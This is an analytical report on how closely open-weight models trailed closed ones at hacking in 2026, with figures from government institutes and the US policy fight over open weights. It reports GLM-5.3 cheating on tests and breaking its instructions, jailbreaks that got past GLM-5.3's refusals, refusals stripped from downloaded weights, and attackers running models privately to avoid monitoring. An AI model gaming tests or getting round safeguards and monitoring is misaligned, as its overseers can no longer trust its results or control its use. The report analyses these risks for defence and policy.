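The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated network. The main one, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attacker starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

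AISI combined these results to estimate a lag of four to seven months. It had earlier estimated six to ten months from unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

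The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

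AISI considered the network results weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or just failed to keep track of a long task. The networks had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI asked again, so refusals barely affected the testing.

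The most important limit of AISI's figures is that they could not show how long open models would take to repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were among the largest AISI had ever recorded. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before then.

### Other estimates from the same months

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of about four months. In overall ability, it rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months.

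CAISI combined many tests with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results, then looked for the closed model whose ability was closest to GLM-5.2's.

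The scores varied much more across individual tests than a single number can show. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on this private test, which no developer could have trained for.

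Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines tests of many subjects into a general index. It found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. AISI's figure for hacking, by contrast, had shrunk.

Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It used METR's data on the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. In Mozilla's calculation, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and the trends are based on a short period.

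### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

The best evidence that open models were further behind came from a joint test of Kimi K3 by the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not gain full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. K3 earned 32% of the available credit by completing earlier stages of the attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

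*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. The result does show that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. When closed models have just improved sharply, an open model can match a closed model from four months ago and still be far behind the current leader.

K3 did better against the simulated company. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network without human help once someone had given it a way in, so a criminal looking for easy targets may not need an exploit for Chrome.

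For an attacker without special access, the practical difference between the closed models and K3 was also smaller than 20 to nothing. The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

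### Measurements since September

After July, open models made much of the jump they had been missing. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 160 on Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. That placed it between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), and five points below Mythos Preview. Epoch AI described this as a lag of six to seven months, and warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

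In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported a closer match. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. On three new, better defended networks, the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 from June, though neither model completed the hardest network. The lag was about five months, and AISI judged that its July estimate had broadly held.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models lagged behind closed ones in general ability. When its weights came out on 4 November, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released in December. Caution by American open-weight developers alone would have done little to lengthen the lag.

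| Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
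| AISI, December | Hacking | About 5 months |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the date each group counted to. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in early November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI counted back from October. If it had counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the same scores would have given a lag of roughly four to six months, which agrees with AISI's estimate.

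The lag also depends on the subject tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that each test suits models from a particular period, so comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests is misleading. Once open and closed models both score nearly 100% on a test, as they do on the school mathematics problems, it can no longer distinguish between them.

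All these estimates count from the public or announced release of a closed model. Raschka points out that the developer may have reached the same capability level earlier in private. The technical lead may therefore be longer than in the table, but defenders outside the company gain nothing from a model they can't use.

### What a few months are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the preparation window matters to defenders. Suppose a new model reveals flaws in many systems on the first day, and owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. The share still vulnerable after *t* months is 0.5^(t/3). Each of the other columns changes one assumption.

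| Length of window | Half repaired every 3 months | Same, but 15% can never be repaired | Half repaired every 6 weeks | Half repaired every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 49% | 16% | 93% |
| 7 months | 20% | 32% | 4% | 87% |
| 10 months | 10% | 23% | 1% | 82% |

If repairs proceed at the first rate, shortening the lag from ten months to four leaves four times as many systems exposed. Delaying an open release by two weeks, roughly what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, reduces the remaining exposure by about 11%, counting two weeks as half a month. The share of systems still exposed falls from 40% to 35% with a four-month lag and from 10% to 9% with a ten-month lag, so a short delay helps most when the lag is already short.

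Real repairs don't follow such a smooth curve, and people keep finding new flaws. The example also counts every system equally, though one unrepaired power station matters more than a thousand home printers.

### Four ways to lengthen the window

**Early access** lets defenders start repairs sooner. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after getting Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months. But the window for repairs is shorter for partners who join later. If K3.1 Pro closed it in November, Glasswing's first partners had seven months and those who joined in June had five. At the example's first rate of repair, 20% of the first partners' systems would still be exposed, compared with 31% for the June group.

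In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues put the end of the window earlier. They judged that GLM-5.3 had already given attackers comparable abilities.

**Limits on distillation** could slow the developers who are catching up, because copying saves them from discovering everything themselves. Closed developers can look for distillation in their traffic, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's filters, and ban the accounts responsible. Withholding Mythos Preview also prevented outsiders from distilling it, because they could not use it.

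The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind at writing exploits. This is plausible because a model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples to copy. If so, fixing K3's weakness would take other training. Z.ai reports that further fine-tuning on simulated tasks raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3. It has not disclosed the training data, so copied answers may have contributed. Still, a developer that can improve this much by practicing on tasks with checkable results would probably keep catching up if distillation stopped, though more slowly.

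Computing costs now do very little to limit attackers. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro on AISI's network for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though each V4-Pro run would be less likely to get far. GLM-5.2 needs a server with eight expensive processors, which a criminal group can buy or rent. Someone with only a home computer has to wait longer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one matched frontier performance within a year.

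**Faster patching** is the change defenders have the most control over. In the example, repairing systems twice as fast achieves as much as doubling the window. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed.

A repair can even help attackers before it reaches users, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. The model read fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For each of six successive versions of the browser, it built a web page that could steal files from any visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation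 and trials.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite a budget of about $100,000, so good layers of defence still mattered.

Security fixes give attackers clues even when the source code isn't public. Anthropic gave 21 security updates for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, which turned them into eight complete attacks. A programme such as Glasswing produces thousands of fixes, and each one helps attackers once an open model can interpret it. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which the researchers think may still be too slow.

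### Attackers who don't want to be watched

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thought that restricting Mythos had made things worse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argued that the record attackers left deterred them from using closed models. A hacker could open false accounts and use prompts to get around the model's refusals, but the company kept logs from which investigators could later learn the hacker's methods and targets. Saxe called this "hiding in a panopticon". When a hacker runs GLM-5.2 on a private server, no company monitors what they do with it.

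Saxe expected a black market to form around such servers, selling unrestricted models to criminals who could not run their own. Meanwhile, many defenders had no access to Mythos, a model that ran under constant supervision. He wanted the best models to reach security teams and their suppliers as fast as possible, even if some attackers also gained access.

There is some evidence of the interest he predicted. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily GLM-5.2's refusals could be overcome. But forum talk is weak evidence of attacks, as OpenAI found when it monitored such sites for misuse of GPT-2. One commenter on Saxe's article wondered why criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's already powerful V4 models earlier. The commenter suggested that large models are hard to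 run privately, and that criminals who rent them would be monitored again.

Saxe also relied on reports that GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Attackers in June therefore still had to choose between a more capable model and one they could run privately, as the Claude Code hackers had in 2025.

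His remedy has a drawback he passes over quickly. Logs help investigators after an attack, so wider access to a Mythos-class model would mean accepting some attacks to learn from them. That may be worthwhile for a model that helps thousands of defenders, but only if the developer notices abuse soon enough.

### Adapting before the window closes

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widespread. She argues that reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so trying to keep an ability scarce permanently will either fail or require very intrusive controls. Society still gets a warning when the ability first appears, and she wants governments and companies to use the time to strengthen their defences.

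The opposing view is that a lag of a few months makes restriction futile, because legitimate users lose access immediately, competitors gain customers, and a patient attacker only has to wait. This objection is convincing against restriction as a permanent barrier. It works against Toner's version only if defenders can't do much in four months, which is often false for software. Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of security bugs in one month.

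How much time a restriction gains depends on how quickly each defender can act. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a defence that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

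A browser maker that updates weekly can use a window of four months. A hospital that replaces its equipment over several years is closer to the last column of the table, where even ten months leaves more than four-fifths of systems exposed. It would gain more from help isolating old machines from the internet than from another month of restriction. The hacking figures also don't apply to biology, where defences such as new vaccines can take years and AISI's tests don't measure the lag.

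## July to October 2026: the dispute over restricting open weights

Most of the strongest open models in these tests were Chinese. In July 2026 US officials discussed restricting Chinese models, while much of the American technology industry publicly defended open weights.

### Washington's response to Kimi K3

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July. Eight days later, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reported that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that the White House had also accused Moonshot of "large scale" theft from American companies, and its headline names Anthropic as a victim.

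Much of the anger was about distillation. Z.ai had faced a similar charge in June, when researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal copy of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment. But Lawfare doubted that copying fully explained K3's performance, and quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying it could not "be explained away by distillation". Ball's view carries some weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. If he is right, better protection against copying would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

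The administration was divided. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly championed open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. A single unnamed source close to the administration told Lawfare that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source did not name the companies.

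Two very different measures were under discussion that summer, a ban on Chinese models and a ban on all open-weight models. Neither could stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights. An American ban would mainly bind American hosting companies and the businesses that use them. In mid-August officials still seemed to be considering how to regulate open models, and no American measure kept Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 that month or Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro in November.

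### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The companies argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expected open models to keep prices down and let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

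The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They added that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They wanted separate legal remedies for unlawful copying, since distillation also has many legitimate uses.

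Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the dispute to the one over open-source software in the 1980s. But a flaw in a model is much harder to repair than one in ordinary software, as Seger's group pointed out in 2023. The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would avoid bans based on vague fear, but the harm may appear only after the weights have spread.

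The argument about defenders is stronger, because Hugging Face needed an open model that month to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But at least six signatories (Amazon, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) already had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Smaller organisations without that access were the defenders who most needed an open model.

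Reports describe different days, so they disagree about whether OpenAI signed. The State of AI lists the 25 original signatories, which do not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) confirms that OpenAI and Google joined over that weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

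The table groups some of the signatories by what they sell.

| Signatories | Main business | How open models affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Chips | More models in use mean more demand for chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Cloud computing and software | Customers rent servers to run open models |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Running models for other companies | Open weights give them models to offer |
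| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Security products | They can adapt a model and run it themselves |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Investing in startups | Startups can build products more cheaply |
| OpenAI, Google | Mostly closed models, in Google's case alongside cloud services | Open models compete with their own |

Axios observed that a company's source of income can help predict its position. Nvidia fits this pattern well, as does Anthropic, whose chief executive had argued that strong open models are hard to control because nobody can revoke or update them. OpenAI fits it poorly, though signing committed it to very little. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

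In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to stop the government from imposing a ban on safety grounds. He thought this worry was reasonable after the export order against Fable 5. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members included SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines. The alliance called on regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

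### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the cyber skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. That is only partly convincing, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks.

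Z.ai published these results. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, while the other two tests concern exploits.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, successes in 2 hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, successes in 6 hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |
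| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

News reports emphasised that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. Its lead over Fable 5 was 0.7 points, or about eleven tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be chance. Z.ai also tested Fable 5 with fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8 turned on, so Opus 4.8 may have handled some of the tasks. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 succeeded less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

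GLM-5.3 did improve on other open models, but the two-hour figures exaggerate by how much. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's writing speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. At those speeds, K3 could produce about as much text in six hours as GLM-5.3 could in two. K3 had 70 successes in six hours and GLM-5.3 had 105 in two, a much smaller gap than the 36 against 105 when both had two hours.

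Z.ai also said that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Some were about 40 years old. Accounts of their severity differ. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 as medium to high, while Axios says more than 1,000 were high or critical. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

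### What two weeks achieved

In a statement carried by TraeAI, Z.ai described its plan as a "staged approach to release". Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings first, and everyone else got the weights on 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

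The delay probably had little practical benefit. Glasswing's first partners had been using Mythos Preview for 143 days when GLM-5.3 came out, about ten times as long as Z.ai's partners had with its model. A team could fix a few urgent flaws in two weeks, but a volunteer who maintains a project alone would struggle to check nine reports, write the fixes and get users to install them. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This could help small projects more than the delay did, because the offer continued after the weights came out.

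Z.ai had also added three protections: a system that screened requests, another that monitored the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The first two worked only on servers whose operators chose to run them, and only the refusal training came with the downloaded weights. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used it.

The licence required the largest hosting businesses to undergo a security review, but this could not stop a criminal from running a private copy. Hugging Face's page for the model records about 410,000 downloads in one month. Some of these were repeats, but there were still too many copies for Z.ai to recall.

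On 17 September, almost three weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, CAISI published an assessment that rated it the best open-weight model at hacking. By contrast, the British and American institutes had tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Delaying a release is more useful if outsiders have time to report what they find and the developer has time to act on it.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

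On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April, and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

If each model had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 4.6 points either way if the attempts were independent, so Anthropic's test did not show a reliable difference between the two models.

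Other results suggest that Mythos Preview was still somewhat better. In the spring it succeeded on 157 of 898 ExploitGym tasks (17.5%) within two hours, while Z.ai reports 105 of 869 (12.1%) for GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tools and measured time differently, so this comparison is also rough. "Nearly as good" is a fair description of GLM-5.3 and is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Anthropic also tried simple methods of bypassing GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated attacks. They worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference matters mainly to people using each company's own service, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can remove its refusals altogether. Le Fil IA (2026), in a French summary of an article in The Decoder, adds that unrestricted versions were already circulating.

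The same summary reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. This seems hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's experiment, in which attempts to attack Chrome failed despite a budget of about $100,000. The difference may be that the $20.40 covers a single successful run against a flaw that was easier to exploit, while Epoch AI was trying to attack recent versions using newly published fixes. The price is also for using the model on Z.ai's servers, where the company could see the attack. A criminal who wanted privacy would have to pay for separate computers.

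### Anthropic's interest and the replies

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings. It earns its money from closed models, it was preparing to sell shares, and customers who believe open models are dangerous have a reason to buy Claude. It also chose which attacks to try and which of its own models to compare.

But CAISI's tests support the main finding about GLM-5.3's abilities, and Z.ai's own scores show a large improvement in writing exploits. The developer jyn, who had independently published a similar warning, noted that Anthropic had a financial motive to discourage the use of open models but still thought the company was right in this case. The finding about refusals is even less surprising, because researchers had been removing refusals from open models since 2023.

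Z.ai had argued in August that a world with open "attack surfaces" also needs an "open shield". Fasano and colleagues partly agree, saying that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. Nvidia argued in July that people can misuse any powerful model and that the risks are "not unique to open systems". The campaign run through Claude Code in 2025 supports Nvidia on that point. But Anthropic could close those hackers' accounts and warn their targets, an advantage of closed systems that Nvidia's answer leaves out.

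On 30 October, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported separate tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 carried out some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other tests. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. Z.ai knew about this problem, and in its own cyber tests it had blocked most websites and removed records of past code changes so that the model could not look up the answers.

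In August, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

### Looking for attacks

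Lambert's observation would be stronger if investigators could usually tell which model an attacker had used. If they could do so in one serious attack out of ten, and criminals had used GLM-5.3 in five such attacks, there would still be a 59% chance that none had been traced to it (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With thirty attacks, the chance would fall to about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The one-in-ten figure is invented, but under any similar assumption the absence of traced attacks is good evidence against a sudden wave of attacks and poor evidence against a handful. Six weeks is also a short time for a criminal group to set up a large model and plan a campaign.

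In August researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that directs a model through a series of steps. The attackers may have used an open-weight model, but the description doesn't establish this, because an open-source agent can also use a closed model.

Saxe cited evidence from CrowdStrike and Google that attackers were already using AI to write malware, the systems that control it, and short scripts for particular break-ins. He expected open models to let attackers do more of this without anyone being able to monitor them, and run long romance and investment frauds with little human effort.

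The two best-documented attacks carried out largely by AI, the Claude Code campaign and the break-in at Hugging Face, involved closed models. This may be because the closed models were better at hacking, or because their developers kept records that made the attacks easier to reconstruct. Abuse imagery, made with much weaker models, is still the clearest case of large-scale harm from open weights.

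### Meta publishes weights again

Meta's decisions in 2026 also made open weights less of a purely Chinese issue. On 8 April it launched Muse Spark, its first closed model, in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. AI Central notes in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* that Meta published neither the model's weights nor a paper describing its design. Meta's newest model was therefore closed when the company became one of the first signatories of the July letter.

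In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder private. The licence's commercial limits gave Meta some control over who could profit from the open model, but very little over what people did with it in private.

This was close to the policy Ben Brooks had described in 2025, in which American companies publish models somewhat behind their best. Such a policy gives businesses an alternative to Chinese models with little loss to the developer. It also limits the added risk, as long as Chinese developers have already published something stronger. Amazon followed with its own open model, Ergo, in December.

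### Three different objections

Some people who wanted limits on K3 or GLM-5.3 feared that anyone could misuse open weights, while others distrusted Chinese companies or the Chinese state. These concerns apply to different models. Commercial competition underlay both, as cheap open models threatened the income of companies selling closed ones. The table applies each concern to four ways of offering a model.

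| Model and how people get it | Misuse without monitoring | Distrust of China | Competition with closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers, 16–27 July | Moonshot can monitor and ban users | Customers send their data to a Chinese company | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 on an American host's servers | The host can monitor, but a user can leave and download the weights | Data can stay in America, though hidden faults from training may remain | Yes |
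| Muse Spark Open, downloaded | Nobody can monitor | Does not apply | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic monitors and filters | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A ban on Chinese models would do little about misuse. A hacker in another country could still download GLM-5.3, and a hacker in America could do so illegally. The ban would also not cover Muse Spark Open, although a skilled user can remove its refusals too. Exempting American open models from federal testing makes sense as a response to distrust of China, but it does not address misuse of those models.

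Publishing weights can ease one worry about Chinese models, because an American hospital could then run K3 without sending Moonshot any data. The hospital would still depend on a model whose training it could not inspect, and on Moonshot for future versions.

*Red Lines*, published in June 2026, focuses more on China's growing power than on data. It describes advanced Chinese AI as "a serious and growing threat" to American national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong models. A ban could reduce those developers' foreign income and influence, but it would also deny American defenders the same tools, and China would keep the models even if no American used them.

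Restricting open models could help or hurt closed developers. Axios pointed out that if open models win, AI becomes more like a commodity and the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic may shrink. But restrictions could also raise the price of AI and slow its adoption, which might hurt those companies too. A closed developer that wants wide adoption may therefore benefit from cheap open models for simple tasks, as long as customers still pay for the best model for hard ones.

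## What each position asks of law and policy

In July 2026 the companies behind the open-weights letter asked the US government to avoid early restrictions. In November Dario Amodei asked for laws on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of AI development. Most proposals about releasing models fit one of five positions, which the table lists from most permissive to most restrictive.

### Five positions and their instruments

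| Position | Who holds it | What they fear most | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote open release | The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan; Nvidia and others who signed the July letter | A few companies, or China, controlling the AI that everyone else uses | Public support for computing and data, and no licence to publish |
| Allow it and monitor | The NTIA in 2024; Ben Brooks, for most models | Losing real benefits because of a mistaken forecast | Regular evidence on risks, with the power to restrict later |
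| Decide openness by tested risk | Elizabeth Seger's group; *Beyond the Binary*; Tse and colleagues | A dangerous model that nobody can recall | Tests with the safeguards removed, and a form of release that fits the result |
| Require testing or approval before release | Anthropic | Companies under commercial pressure judging their own products | Outside evaluation by law, and a public body that can block a release |
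| Slow or halt frontier development | Signatories of the 2023 pause letter; the AI Futures Project | AI that people cannot control, whether or not anyone has released it | Limits on training, and eventually an international agreement |

Some people hold more than one position. Amodei, for example, wants both compulsory testing and a slower pace.

Promoting open release mostly requires government support. The US government's July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), encourages open models but lets developers choose between open and closed release. It also proposes making computing power easier for startups and academics to get. Such a policy should produce more good open models, but it gives officials no way to stop a dangerous one.

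Monitoring relies on audits and disclosure. In 2024 the NTIA advised the government to standardise audits of models and to require them where appropriate. It considered closed models a good indicator of what open models would later be able to do. Open models lagged closed ones by a few months in 2026, so officials who monitor closed models get about that much warning. Passing a law usually takes longer, so monitoring protects people only if the government already has the power to act on what it learns.

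A rule based on tested risk needs a threshold, a test and a range of release options. The developer measures what the model can do without its safeguards and chooses the option that fits the result. A rule requiring a regulator's approval can use the same tests, but the regulator decides and can refuse. California's vetoed SB 1047 fell between the two, because developers would have written their own safety plans and the state could have sued careless developers.

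Slowing development requires control over training. A government could cap the computing power used in one training run, or make companies wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Inspectors would need to be able to tell what a data centre is being used for, and a worldwide halt would require such inspectors in China as well as America.

### One model released in two ways

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a model, X, that took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. With its refusals removed, X can write working exploits for 20% of the flaws in a test, compared with 12% for the best open-weight model and 30% for the best closed model. X gives little help with biology.

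| Position | If the company publishes X's weights | If it keeps X closed |
|---|---|---|
| Promote open release | It may publish at once | It may sell access at once |
| Allow and monitor | It publishes, discloses its tests, and officials look for attacks | The same, with the company's usage records as extra evidence |
| Tested risk | The rise from 12% to 20% probably means vetted users only at first | It can release X with filters and monitoring |
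| Testing or approval | The regulator tests X without refusals and may say no | The regulator also tests the filters, so approval is more likely |
| Slow or halt | A low enough cap on training would have prevented X | Keeping X closed makes no difference |

Now suppose that a month later a Chinese developer publishes a model that also scores 20%. Withholding X's weights gave defenders a month to prepare, but continuing to withhold them protects almost nobody. People who want to promote open release would add that the restriction gave the Chinese company customers. People who want to halt development would conclude instead that controls on release come too late.

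### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Unless the model is open, its developer must also write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. European Commission guidelines rule out licences that require some businesses to sign a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence has such a clause for companies that sell access to the model, so K3 would probably not qualify, though a model under DeepSeek's MIT licence could.

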